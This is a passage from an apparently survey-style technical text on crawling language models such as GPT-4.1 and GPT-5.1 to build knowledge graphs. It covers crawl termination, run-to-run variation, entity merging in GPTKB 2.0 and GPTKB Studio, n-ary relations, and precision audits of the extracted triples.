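The same group later crawled GPT-4.1 from the same seed to the same depth. *GPTKB v1.5* reports that this took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. The resulting graph has about twice as many entities as the GPT-4o-mini graph but only half as many triples per entity. Both crawls stopped at a depth that people had chosen, so the similar totals don't mean that the two models hold similar amounts of knowledge. A third crawl, of GPT-5.1, took 70 days and cost $6,992 for 38.4 million triples, because Hu and colleagues also had the software work out during the crawl which names refer to the same thing.

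Using a single prompt removes the checks that LMCRAWL relied on. The model can return an empty list for an unfamiliar subject, but it cannot answer "Don't know" for a single relation, and its objects don't have to be confirmed with a second wording of the question. The prompt also affects how many triples the model writes. In early trials, GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same number for every subject, famous or not, so Hu and colleagues added a hint that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones 5 or 10. In the finished graph, 860,000 entities have 10 triples, 66,000 have 50, and most of the others have close to 10 or 50. Both numbers appear in the hint, so an entity's triple count is poor evidence of how much information the model has about it.

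Hu and colleagues also repeated the request for Vannevar Bush 100 times. Fifty-two answers had about 21 triples each, and 32 had about 38. Among the 52 shorter answers, pairs shared about two-thirds of their triples on average. A crawl queries the model about each entity only once and keeps whichever answer it gets.

### Why "whale" stays unexplored

GPTKB's filter keeps general concepts out of the queue, and its prompt includes the instruction "If the subject is not a named entity, return an empty list." Even if someone made "whale" the seed, a model that followed this instruction would return nothing, and the crawl would end at once. Hu and colleagues kept the instruction for GPT-5.1.

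After crawling GPT-4o-mini, Hu and colleagues had the model arrange the entities' classes into a hierarchy. This hierarchy can supply edges like whale to mammal, but not mammal to lungs.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write an encyclopedia article about each subject and followed the links in the articles to find new subjects. They excluded general terms such as "engineer" because these led to thin articles that kept leading back to each other. In their crawl of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the model wrote about a million articles with 70 million links, but after the software removed repeats and general terms, only about one link per article led to a new subject.

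A crawl can still include concepts. Cohen and colleagues' mixed seeds included whale, donkey, maple and rose, and LMCRAWL treated them like any other seed. *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models* (2023) describes a crawl only of concepts. The software prompts the model to say whether a concept has subconcepts and to list them, then places them in a hierarchy and repeats the process for each one. It could reach "whale" from "mammal", but it would not reach "lungs" because it follows only the subconcept relation.

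Small concept crawls can also be very sensitive to the seed. *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports crawls with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from the early ChatGPT period. The seed "coastal ecosystems" produced 5 concepts. With a capital C, it produced 18 in one run and 20 in another. The Portuguese equivalent, "ecossistemas costeiros", produced 36, or 24 with a capital letter. Most of these seeds had only one run, so some of the differences may be chance, but a graph is not a dependable description of the model if capitalizing one letter gives it about four times as many concepts.

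### Crawls that end and crawls that don't

The queue shrinks only while answers contain, on average, less than one new entity each. At first nearly every name is new, so the queue grows quickly. On a limited topic, the answers soon begin to repeat recorded names, and the queue eventually empties. The queue never empties if the model keeps producing new names, whether real or invented.

Nobody knows whether the crawls of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 would have ended without the depth limit. To study the question on a smaller scale, Giordano and Razniewski restricted the GPTKB method to three topics: ancient Babylon, the American sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of 40 large German companies. They call the resulting graphs miniGPTKBs. They changed the prompts to tell the model to return nothing for a subject outside the topic and to reject irrelevant names when filtering.

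They ran each crawl ten times with identical settings, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with English prompts. They set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero. They then varied one setting at a time for Babylon. The table gives averages.

| Crawl | Runs that ended | Entities | Triples | Deepest round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 11,671 | 20 |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 10 of 10 | 163 | 1,137 | 11 |
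| DAX 40 | 10 of 10 | 274 | 1,656 | 8 |
| Babylon, ten seeds | 10 of 10 | 1,683 | 11,871 | 20 |
| Babylon, temperature 1 | 10 of 10 | 1,706 | 11,920 | 20 |
| Babylon, ten languages | 7 of 10 | 3,896 | 30,134 | 19 |
| Babylon, gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 | 5,689 | 23 |
| Babylon, Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 | 4,131 | 21 |
| Babylon, Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 | 2.5 million | 25 |
| Babylon, DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 | 1.2 million | 24 |
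| Babylon, Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 | 16,550 | 6 |

A Babylon crawl with GPT-4.1-mini in English took about three hours. Giordano and Razniewski stopped the crawls that were still running after 96 hours, by which time Llama 4 Scout had produced more than 200 times as many triples as GPT-4.1-mini. They judged most of the triples from the unfinished crawls to be invented.

In the Italian, German and French crawls, the model kept generating longer names for the same things. For example, it produced "governo di Elam" (the government of Elam, an ancient kingdom east of Babylonia) and also the government of Elam during the Babylonian period. The model can always add another qualification to a name like this, and the software treats each version as a new subject.

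The other models failed in several ways. Llama 4 Scout listed codes in the style of Wikidata's identifiers, such as Q768509, many of them invented. Despite the topic restriction, it also included Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. DeepSeek-R1 accepted "section of Babylon" as a named entity. Teuken 7B, a small European model, often broke the required format. In one case it kept adding the syllable "mu" to a Babylonian king's name, and each repetition counted as a new entity.

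Giordano and Razniewski suspect that whether a crawl ends depends on the model and perhaps on how much it invents. Later results suggest that the rest of the set-up matters too. Giordano and colleagues crawled Babylon in German and Italian with Llama 3.3 70B, and both crawls ended within 40 minutes, even without software to merge different names for the same thing. In the same experiments, a crawl with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, was still running when a six-hour limit stopped it, although the model had previously finished twice in about an hour. One difference is that Gemma 4 26B, rather than gpt-oss-120b itself, filtered the entities this time, and it may have let more names through.

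These small crawls cannot show whether a crawl of everything would end, since a single topic that sets off endless invention would keep it running. Giordano and Razniewski suggest a rule for judging an unfinished crawl. A topic seems to need at most about 20 rounds, so if a general crawl stops at depth *n*, the topics it had reached by depth *n* − 20 should be complete. The two crawls that each produced about 100 million triples stopped at depth 10, so by this rule neither has completed even its first topic. A narrow topic like the DAX 40 needs only about eight rounds and could be complete if the crawl reached it very early, but one as broad as Babylon could not.

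### Ten runs of the same crawl

Repeated runs with GPT-4.1-mini gave graphs of similar size, but the entities in them differed considerably. To compare two runs, Giordano and Razniewski divided the number of entities that occur in both by the number that occur in at least one:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In their example, one run finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. Only one of the four distinct names is in both, so the overlap is 0.25, even though two of the names clearly refer to the same temple.

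They therefore also counted semantic matches. Software converts each name into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two names match if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.95. The two names for the temple match, so two of the three entities in the first run and both entities in the second have a match in the other run. These shares average 83.3%.

Semantic matching gives much higher figures, but the two measures are on different scales. If two runs have *n* entities each and share *s* of them, the overlap is *s*/(2*n* − *s*). An overlap of 0.33 therefore means the runs share about half their entities. The middle column below gives this converted share, assuming the runs are equally large.

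| Topic | Overlap by exact name | Share with an exact match | Share with a semantic match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 0.33 | about 50% | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 0.41 | about 58% | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 0.51 | about 68% | 69.0% |

Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed", but on a common scale, allowing for different wording adds only about eight percentage points for Babylon and one for the DAX 40. Most of the differences seem to be in which entities the crawl finds.

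Their closer comparison of two Babylon runs supports this. The first run had 1,060 entities with no exact match in the second, and only 152 of them had a semantic match there. The threshold of 0.95 is strict and probably misses some pairs, so Giordano and Razniewski also examined 20 of the missing entities by hand. Five were in the second run under another name, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk", and two were there as descriptions that the filter had not accepted as entities. The other 13 were missing because the second run never found a link to them. For ten of these, the second run had not found the entity that had led to them in the first run.

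One omission can therefore remove a whole branch of the graph. If a run never reaches a certain king, it also misses everyone it would have found only through him, even though the model might have described them well if asked.

The answers about a single entity vary too. Hammurabi had 14 triples in one run and 40 in another, and all 14 were among the 40. The Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, had the same seven triples in two runs and none in the other eight. Well-known entities are more stable. In the Babylon runs, 72% of the entities with the most facts in Wikidata had a semantic match in another run, compared with 49% of those not in Wikidata.

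### Changing the seed, temperature, language and model

The ten seeds for Babylon ranged from King Hammurabi to the minor goddess Tashmetum and *tamkaru*, a word for merchants. Repeated runs from one seed overlapped by 0.33. Runs from different seeds also overlapped by 0.33, and raising the temperature to 1 gave 0.32, so neither change added much to the variation between runs.

The seed matters little, probably because well-known entities have so many links that a crawl soon reaches them from almost anywhere. Hu and colleagues point out that New York and the Second World War are each one hop from Vannevar Bush. The concept crawls from "coastal ecosystems" had no such well-connected centre, which may be why their seeds mattered more.

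Language had by far the largest effect. The number of entities ranged from 412 in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian, where the crawl had not finished. After machine translation into English, the overlap between languages was only 0.06, and 28% of entities had a semantic match. Translation errors account for some of the low overlap, because a slightly different rendering of a name counts as a mismatch, but they can't explain the almost thirtyfold difference in the number of entities.

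For the three models that finished, the overlap was 0.27, not far below the 0.33 between runs of GPT-4.1-mini. Larger crawls diverge much more. Saeed and Razniewski started GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 from Vannevar Bush and compared the first 120,000 subjects of each. Only 7.3% were common to all three. This does not directly measure how much the models' knowledge differs, since a subject missing from one model's first 120,000 may have been further back in its queue.

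### Combining several runs

The ten Babylon runs together contain 53,320 different triples. Giordano and Razniewski counted how many of them appear in at least a given number of runs.

| Found in at least | Babylon triples |
|---|---|
| 1 run | 53,320 |
| 2 runs | 20,859 |
| 3 runs | 12,738 |
| 5 runs | 6,532 |
| 10 runs | 1,160 |

About 61% of the triples occur in only one run, and an average run contains just over a fifth of the total. Some of this variation between runs is due to wording, since the count requires an exact match, but a single crawl still misses a great deal of what is in the model.

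Keeping only the entities shared by several runs gives a more stable graph. Giordano and Razniewski took the entities common to runs 1 to 3, to runs 4 to 6, and to runs 7 to 9. The share of semantic matches between these three sets was 75%, up from 58% between single runs. This method takes three times as many requests and leaves only 564 to 689 entities per set, compared with about 1,670 in a single run.

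For the published graphs, they used a looser rule, keeping every triple that appears in at least three of the ten runs. This leaves 12,738 triples for Babylon, slightly more than an average single run. They did not check whether the triples are true, and agreement between runs cannot show that they are.

### GPTKB Studio

In November 2026 Giordano and colleagues presented GPTKB Studio, an open-source web application for running a crawl without writing code. The user picks a model, a topic, a seed and a language, and can set limits on the number of entities, the depth, the running time and the cost. One model can supply the triples while a cheaper one does the filtering. The finished graph has a page for each entity, and users can download it as a database.

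During a crawl, the application shows how many objects are still waiting. This number should rise and then fall to zero. If it keeps rising and the log fills with near-identical names, the crawl is out of control, and the user can stop it before it uses up the budget.

The crawl can reach entities the user might not have expected. A crawl about San Francisco, for example, went from the Golden Gate Bridge to Alcatraz and then to Al Capone, who was a prisoner there.

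The software also merges different names for the same entity during the crawl, which requires about eight times as many requests per triple. Using Llama 3.3 70B, an English crawl of Babylon took nearly four and a half hours with merging and 42 minutes without it. The merged graph had 662 entities instead of 1,561, partly because the software did not query the same entity again under another name.

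The largest crawl that Giordano and colleagues report had Germany as its topic and Berlin as its seed, and used only Gemma 4 26B. It collected 29,423 entities and 223,237 triples in 6.3 days. Its rate rose from about 1,070 triples an hour in the first 20 hours to 2,430 in the last 20, probably because the software could reuse more of its earlier decisions about names. The crawl ended when its queue was empty, which means that Gemma's answers contained no further names that the software accepted as new and relevant. Gemma may hold much more information about Germany that the crawl never reached, or that Gemma left out of its single answer about each entity.

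Models also differ greatly in how much they write about each subject. In short test crawls of Babylon, Llama 3.3 70B gave about 10 triples per entity and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about 106. Longer answers usually add more names to the queue, so a model that writes more can produce a much larger graph.

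## Deciding when two names are the same node

The software running a crawl has to decide whether each name in an answer refers to something already in the graph. The crawls of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 compared spellings, creating a node for each new spelling and reusing the existing node for a familiar one. But one thing can have several names, called synonyms, such as "New York City" and "The Big Apple". Different things can also share a name, which makes them homonyms. "Munich", for example, is both the capital of Bavaria and a 2005 film by Steven Spielberg.

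### Names without identifiers

Wikidata avoids the problem by giving every entry its own code. David Bowman, for example, is Q4886422, and another David Bowman would have a different code. A language model learns mostly from ordinary text, where such codes are rare, so its answers contain names without anything to identify which person or thing each name refers to.

Asking the model to add the Wikidata code to each name did not work, at least with older models. Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, gave GPT-4 the names of 30,000 Wikidata entries and asked for their codes. It got 0.73% right. It often gave the same code for different entries, and about a fifth of the distinct codes it produced do not exist. It got 37% right on ICD-10, the international list of disease codes. Doctors and insurers often write these codes next to the names of diseases, and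 accuracy rose with the number of web pages on which a code and its name appear together.

A model may also be more likely to get a code right when the code resembles the name it stands for. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) cites an accuracy of only 8% for GPT-4o on the arbitrary codes of the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical vocabulary, and contrasts these with gene symbols, which resemble the names of the genes. Newer models may have memorized more codes, but a large crawl mostly turns up obscure entities, whose codes rarely appear in text.

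The model may still distinguish things that share a name. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, as they read names in sentences. In the smaller Llama 2 model, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state start out mixed together but form separate clusters by the eighth layer. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 for ambiguous names, and between 0.66 and 0.8 for entities with several names. Scores were lower when an entity's names were very different, such as 0.5 for the Spanish basketball club Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

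The models used the surrounding sentence to tell the two Georgias apart. When a model writes "Georgia" as the object of a triple, the only context left is the triple itself, and software that stores only the name discards that too.

### False paths and broken paths

If Munich the city and Munich the film share a node, the graph has a false path from the actor Mathieu Amalric to Bavaria. With separate nodes, a path from Amalric through the film leads to something connected with the film, such as Spielberg.

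Synonyms cause the opposite problem. The triples (Versailles, located in, Île-de-France) and (Île-de-France region, located in, France) use two names for the same region, and if each name gets its own node, no path connects Versailles to France. A crawl partly makes up for this because the software queries the model about both names, and "Île-de-France" will probably get its own edge to France. But this takes a second request and splits the facts about the region between two nodes.

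In *Has Large-Scale Named-Entity Network Analysis Been Resting on a Flawed Assumption?*, Fegley and Torvik (2013) measured both errors in a network of 3.17 million biomedical authors. An edge connects two authors if they published a paper together between 2003 and 2007. An algorithm had determined which names belonged to the same person with about 98% accuracy. When Fegley and Torvik instead identified every author by surname and initials, the number of nodes fell to 2.18 million, and the average shortest path between two of them fell from 5.9 steps to 4.5.

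Merging different people into one node caused most of the distortion, while splitting one person into several nodes had little effect. Julia A. Kenniston and Jon A. Kenniston had no co-authors in common, but merging them as "J. A. Kenniston" connects two unrelated groups of people. When Monika J. Hjortaas is split into "M. Hjortaas" and "M. J. Hjortaas", the two nodes still share a co-author, so most paths remain but become longer.

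The exact figures don't apply to an elicited graph, because initials fuse far more people than full names do, and co-authorship has no direction, whereas a path through triples can only follow the arrows. The imbalance probably does still apply. A single fused node falsely connects everything that points to one of its meanings to everything that the other meaning points to. This is particularly harmful to a search for short paths, because the search will find these false shortcuts.

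### Why clustering afterwards is not enough

The usual way to clean up a graph is to finish it first and then group its names. *CESI* (Vashishth, Jain and Talukdar, 2018) does this for triples extracted from documents. It gives each name one embedding and moves two embeddings closer together if there is evidence that the names are equivalent, such as the rare word shared by "Warren Buffett" and "Buffett". It then groups nearby embeddings and treats each group as one entity.

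This works for synonyms. A later system, described in *Open Knowledge Graphs Canonicalization using Variational Autoencoders* (2020), correctly grouped "kodagu" with "coorg", two names for the same Indian district that look nothing alike. But it also wrongly grouped Bill Cosby, Bill Maher, Bill Doolin and Bill Nye together.

Grouping only merges nodes, so this method cannot separate homonyms. "Munich" has one embedding, so all its mentions end up in the same group at any threshold, whether they refer to the city or the film.

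After crawling GPT-4o-mini, Hu and colleagues clustered the relation and class names. Starting with the most frequent relation names, the software merged each name into the most similar of the more frequent ones if the similarity passed a threshold, which was lower for rare names. This reduced 788,000 relation names to 567,000, and the same procedure reduced 103,000 class names to 4,715. They removed duplicate entities only among humans, merging two people with the same date of birth if their names had similar embeddings and 30% of their triples were identical. A rule like this can merge "John F. Kennedy" with "John Fitzgerald Kennedy", but it doesn't apply to cities or films.

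A homonym can also make a crawl miss facts before any clean-up begins. The software queues each name only once, so if the model answers the request about "Munich" with facts about the city, there are no facts about the film to separate out later.

### GPTKB 2.0

For their crawl of GPT-5.1, Hu and colleagues therefore had the software decide what each name refers to while the crawl was running. They call the method and the resulting graph GPTKB 2.0. Each node has an identifier, a main name or label, a one-sentence description and a list of other names, called aliases. These are three of the nodes, with the descriptions slightly shortened:

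| Identifier | Label | Description | Aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| E6961 | Île-de-France region | Most populous region of France | Île-de-France |
| E21335 | Munich | Capital of the German state of Bavaria | München |
| E854833 | Munich | 2005 historical drama thriller film | none |

Two nodes can have the same label if their descriptions differ. To see how the film got its own node, suppose the graph contains only the city when the crawl reaches Mathieu Amalric.

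1. The software asks GPT-5.1 for triples about Amalric and includes Amalric's description in the prompt. One of the answers is (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich).
2. The cheaper GPT-5-mini decides whether the object is a named entity, with the whole triple in view. Context matters even here, because "01099" is a postcode when it follows (Neustadt Dresden, postalCode) and a band when it follows (Frisch, partOfBand).
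3. The software finds the five existing entities with the most similar labels. GPT-5-mini sees the triple and the candidates' descriptions, and chooses one candidate, "none of above" or "unsure". The city is a poor match for an actor's notable work, so the right choice is "none of above".
4. GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity, using the triple to work out which Munich it is.
5. The software looks for existing entities labelled exactly "Munich" and picks the five whose descriptions are most similar to the new one. GPT-5-mini compares the descriptions. If none of them match, the film becomes a new node, and when its turn comes, the prompt will contain its description.

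When GPT-5-mini finds a match, the name becomes an alias of the existing entity. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives the example of (Emerald City, contrastsWith, The Big Apple), whose object, "The Big Apple", became an alias of New York City. If the match is uncertain, the object stays in its triple without an identifier.

Step 5 compares descriptions to handle very common names. The finished graph has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", and the five candidates in step 3 will often not include the right one.

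Making these decisions one at a time would be too slow. Hu and colleagues estimate that an earlier method would need a year to make 38 million of them. But making them all at once creates duplicate nodes. Suppose the software simultaneously processes "Munich, Germany", the place where BMW was founded, and "Munich", a major city in Europe. If neither is in the graph yet, the software finds no match for either and creates two nodes.

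The software therefore groups the waiting names by similarity and takes only the oldest mention from each group. The others wait for a later batch, when the oldest one will already be in the graph. Once a name has gone through matching more than 50 times, the software processes all its mentions together. It also reuses a decision without consulting the model if the same relation and object have occurred together more than 50 times and always led to the same entity. Hu and colleagues checked 100 of these reused decisions in a smaller graph and found no errors.

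### What the crawl of GPT-5.1 produced

The software reduced 2,316,275 labels to 1,592,185 entities. The United States alone has 128 names. The software also separated homonyms, so 131,990 of the entities share 41,275 labels. It made 47.7 million requests to the models, but only about a million were for facts. The crawl stopped before reaching roughly 600,000 of the entities, so they appear only as objects.

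Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases of each kind of decision by hand.

| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merged, same name | 98 of 100 |
| Merged, different names | 91 of 100 |
| Kept apart, same name | 100 of 100 |
| Kept apart, different names | 95 of 100 |

These are good results, although a perfect score on 100 cases is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The errors are often subtle. One of the two wrong merges of identical names combined Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a sixteenth-century duke of Urbino, with a later Eleonora Gonzaga who married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II. When the names were different, the software wrongly merged GSettings, an interface through which Linux programs save their settings, with dconf, the system that usually stores them.

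The last figure in the table is probably too high. For each of 100 random entities, Hu and colleagues looked for duplicates among the 20 entities with the most similar names. They acknowledge that this check can miss duplicates with very different names. The software also searches for candidates by name similarity, so it and the check are likely to miss the same duplicates.

Some long lists of aliases also look suspicious. "Minister of Defence" has 77 names, perhaps because the software merged the defence ministers of several countries.

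Hu and colleagues tested the comparison of descriptions by building a graph of 2.3 million triples without it. They examined 100 names that the software had merged into existing entities, and for 22 of them the graph still contained at least one other copy of the same entity. With the full method, only 5 of 100 entities had duplicates, but the samples are not quite comparable. A sample of merged names favours entities that come up often, which have had more chances to be duplicated.

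The smaller graph also had 5 wrong merges among 100 names that should have become new entities. Hu and colleagues suggest that comparing descriptions could have caught them. But in the method they describe, only names without a match in step 3 reach that comparison, so it can add merges but can't undo them.

Deciding which names are the same node affects even a simple count, such as the number of Eurozone members. When every label is its own node, 365 nodes are members. GPTKB 2.0 has 30, and the true number is 21 countries. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to difficulty distinguishing countries from their governments. The problem is partly one of defining what counts as the same thing, which sometimes has no clear answer. In one of the crawls by Giordano and colleagues, GPT-6-Luna could not determine whether Soraya Taheri, a character in *The Kite Runner*, appeared in the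 novel or in the film based on it.

Merging during the crawl also avoids repeated requests about the same entity. Hu and colleagues ran two crawls on ancient Babylon, one with matching and one without, until each had 2,700 entities. In the crawl with matching, 883 of the entities had 4,670 names between them. The crawl without matching found only 447 of those 883, and it also combined Paris the city with Paris the Trojan prince.

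### Relations that hide a third argument

Relation and class names have synonyms too, such as "isLocatedIn" and "locatedIn", or "Film" and "Movie". GPTKB 2.0 matches them in a single round, because Hu and colleagues found that homonyms were rare among them. For relations, 89% of the merges they checked were correct, and 91% of the names kept separate had different meanings. For classes, the figures were 87% and 94%. A graph of everyday concepts would probably need the full procedure, since many common nouns have several meanings. "Crane", for example, can mean a bird or a machine.

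Even after merging, the graph has 207,633 relations. Many differ only because the model put part of the fact into the relation's name. One triple is (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km). A distance involves two places and a length, but a triple has room for only a subject and an object, so Dresden ended up in the relation. Merging cannot fix this, because the distance to Leipzig is a different relation from the distance to Dresden. The triple also contains no node for Dresden, so a search for paths from Chemnitz to Dresden cannot use it.

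The problem is much older than language models. Noy and Rector (2006), in *Defining N-ary Relations on the Semantic Web*, a note for the web standards body W3C, discuss a purchase in which John buys a book called *Lenny the Lion* from an online shop for $15 as a birthday gift. Separate triples for the book, the shop and the price would lose track of which price belongs to which book as soon as John bought another. Their solution is to make the purchase itself a node:

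- (Purchase 1, has buyer, John)
- (Purchase 1, has object, *Lenny the Lion*)
- (Purchase 1, has seller, books.example.com)
- (Purchase 1, has amount, $15)
- (Purchase 1, has purpose, birthday gift)

This keeps the fact together but changes the paths. All five arrows leave the purchase, so none leads from John to the book. In another of Noy and Rector's examples, an arrow leads from a patient to a diagnosis node, and arrows lead from that node to the disease and its probability. The patient is then two hops from the disease instead of one. The length of a path can therefore depend on how someone chose to write down the facts.

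Wikidata keeps the main triple and attaches the extra information to it as qualifiers. For example, the marriage of the actors George C. Scott and Colleen Dewhurst can have the start and end dates 1960 and 1965. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026) report in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* that about 332 million of Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements, or 20%, had at least one qualifier at the start of 2025. This share overstates how many everyday facts need a qualifier because, by their counts, more than half of the qualified statements name a publication's author and give that person's position in the author list.

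Other qualifiers are essential. Falquet and Aljalbout give the example of a web address that is IBM's official website only in Germany, so omitting the qualifier would be misleading. GPTKB 2.0's triples have no place for such conditions. The model can leave them out, put them in the relation as it did with Dresden, or write them into the object as a phrase that doesn't link to any further nodes.

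### Wrong merges or duplicates

GPTKB Studio uses the same procedure with whichever models the user chooses. Giordano and colleagues tested it mainly on small crawls in which Llama 3.3 70B supplied the facts and Qwen3.8-27B did the matching. One of them judged a sample of cases without knowing how the software had classified them. Of 61 merges, 78% were correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 89%. Of 55 names the software had classified as new, 82% had no match among the candidates.

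These figures are below those for GPTKB 2.0. The choice of matching model probably explains part of the difference. When Hu and colleagues compared models on 100 matching decisions, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 both got 99% right, but the smaller GPT-5-nano got 86%. The topics were also difficult. In a crawl about Babylon, many names refer to closely related things, and a typical error was to merge "Sonnengott", German for "sun god", into Shamash, a particular sun god. Some of the test crawls were in German or Italian, and Giordano and colleagues' samples were smaller.

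The finished graphs still had fewer duplicates than graphs built without matching. Giordano and colleagues sampled pairs of entities with the most similar names and found no duplicates among 69 pairs, compared with 4 among 68 without matching. All five pairs with identical names were correctly kept separate.

GPTKB Studio lets the user make merging more cautious by limiting the candidates to existing entities whose names are, for example, at least 90% similar to the new one. Entities with exactly the same name always remain candidates. In the Babylon crawls, this raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87%, but the graph had 1,104 entities instead of 662. Giordano and colleagues attribute the increase to duplicates. Some of the extra entities may be real discoveries, though, since the cautious crawl collected 1,729 names compared with 1,195.

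A stricter rule like this would prevent many correct merges of names that look different, such as "The Big Apple" and "New York City". It would also do little to separate homonyms, because the two Eleonora Gonzagas have exactly the same name.

Whether duplicates or wrong merges are worse depends on how the graph is used. Duplicates are worse for counting, for example, the members of the Eurozone. Wrong merges are usually worse for finding paths, because they connect unrelated things, while a duplicate often leaves another route open. A wrong merge can also cause more errors later in the crawl. Once "GSettings" is recorded as an alias of dconf, later mentions of GSettings will probably be assigned to dconf too, and the crawl may never query the model about GSettings itself.

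A duplicate is easier to repair than a wrong merge, since clustering can still merge it after the crawl. To undo a wrong merge, someone has to work out which triples belong to which entity. GPTKB 2.0 keeps the evidence needed for this. On the graph's website, Hu and colleagues show the triple behind each alias and the candidates GPT-5-mini chose from, so a reader who doubts a path can check whether its middle node is a single entity.

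## How accurate and how complete the graph is

A graph about whales can have three kinds of error. It may contain a false triple, such as (whale, breathes with, gills). It may lack a true one, such as (whale, descends from, land mammals), because no prompt elicits it from the model. Or it may lack a true one, such as (whale, has, lungs), because the model's list of facts omitted it, although asking how whales breathe would have elicited it.

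Precision shows only what share of the extracted triples are false. Recall, measured against a reference set of facts, drops by the same amount whether the model lacks a fact or just leaves it out of its output. To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to try another prompt or look inside the model.

### Checking GPT-4.1's triples

Ghosh and colleagues estimated the precision of GPTKB v1.5, the graph extracted from GPT-4.1. They sampled 100 triples from each layer of the crawl. For each triple, they searched the web for its subject and object and gave the top five snippets to Llama 3.1 70B, which labelled the triple true, plausible or false. It labelled 75% true and another 5.5% plausible.

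Sampling every layer equally gives the few entities near the seed as much weight as the many more further out. This hardly affects the result, because accuracy was about the same at every depth, which is a little surprising since deeper entities are more obscure. The share of entities that also appear in Wikidata fell with depth and averaged 43% across layers.

Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge. But MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, so the model only has to pick the right answer. In a crawl, the model has to write the statements itself, including ones about obscure subjects such as small villages and little-known albums.

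Accuracy also varied somewhat by domain:

| Subject area | Judged false | Judged plausible | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 27.3% | 0% | 72.7% |
| Sports | 24.1% | 8.4% | 67.5% |
| Science | 23.8% | 5.6% | 70.6% |
| Business | 23.0% | 8.1% | 68.9% |
| Organizations | 20.0% | 7.8% | 72.2% |
| People | 19.3% | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Places | 17.5% | 6.8% | 75.7% |

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low shares of true triples in business and sports to the many numbers and changing facts in those domains, which seems reasonable. They also suggest that politics has no merely plausible triples because political discourse is polarized. A small sample is a simpler explanation, since 8 true and 3 false triples would give exactly the percentages for politics.

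To see what the errors looked like, they checked random triples by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify. In 32 of them, the subject was real but the object was wrong, though usually related to the right answer. One triple named William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley, a US president who died in 1901, had represented the 17th.

Another nine had an ambiguous, obscure or possibly nonexistent subject, such as "John Stewart (British Army officer, died 1811)". Some of these triples may be true. The last nine had a nonsensical relation. For example, the television series *Connections* "has method" tt0078588, which is its code in the film database IMDb. Ghosh and colleagues think these mostly come from the software that merged similar relation names after the crawl. If so, GPT-4.1 probably wrote a sensible relation, and almost a fifth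 of the apparent errors are not the model's.

### Why 75% and 94.5% are hard to compare

Hu and colleagues report much higher accuracy for GPTKB 2.0, their graph from GPT-5.1. One of them checked 200 random triples against the web and found 94.5% true, 2.5% plausible, 1% implausible and 2% false. A second author checked 100 of the same triples and found 90% true. The two gave the same label to 90 of those 100 triples.

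GPT-5.1 may well be more accurate than GPT-4.1, but the two evaluations also differ in who judged the triples, what the judges could see and how the triples were sampled. The judges of GPTKB 2.0 had a description of each subject. A triple about "John Martin" is much easier to confirm if the judge knows that this John Martin represented South Carolina in the Continental Congress. But GPT-5.1 also wrote the descriptions, so a judge may accept a triple partly because it fits the model's own description, a risk that Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

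The table collects the available figures.

| Model that wrote the triples | Judge | Description of subject | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 70B, fixed searches | No | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | First author | Yes | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Second author | Yes | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | Language model, own searches | Yes | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Llama 4 Scout, fixed searches | No | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.7, own searches | No | 76.2% |
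| GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, own searches | No | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.1, in a model-selection test | Human | No | 83.5% |

The evaluation by Llama 4 Scout used the method closest to that of the GPT-4.1 audit, with fixed search queries and no descriptions. Llama 4 Scout labelled 19.9% of GPT-5.1's triples false, and the audit found 19.5% false for GPT-4.1, so the two graphs look almost equally inaccurate under similar conditions.

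Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could choose their own searches, labelled only 1.7% and 1.4% of the triples false, respectively. They classed many more as plausible. A fixed search probably brought up the wrong page for a good number of the "false" triples in both graphs.

The 83.5% comes from a test that Hu and colleagues ran before the crawl to choose a model. They elicited triples about 100 random entities and assessed 200 of the triples by hand, without descriptions. The result is 11 points below their later 94.5%. GPT-5.1 wrote the triples and a person checked them both times, so a change of model can't explain the gap, though the choice of entities may explain part of it.

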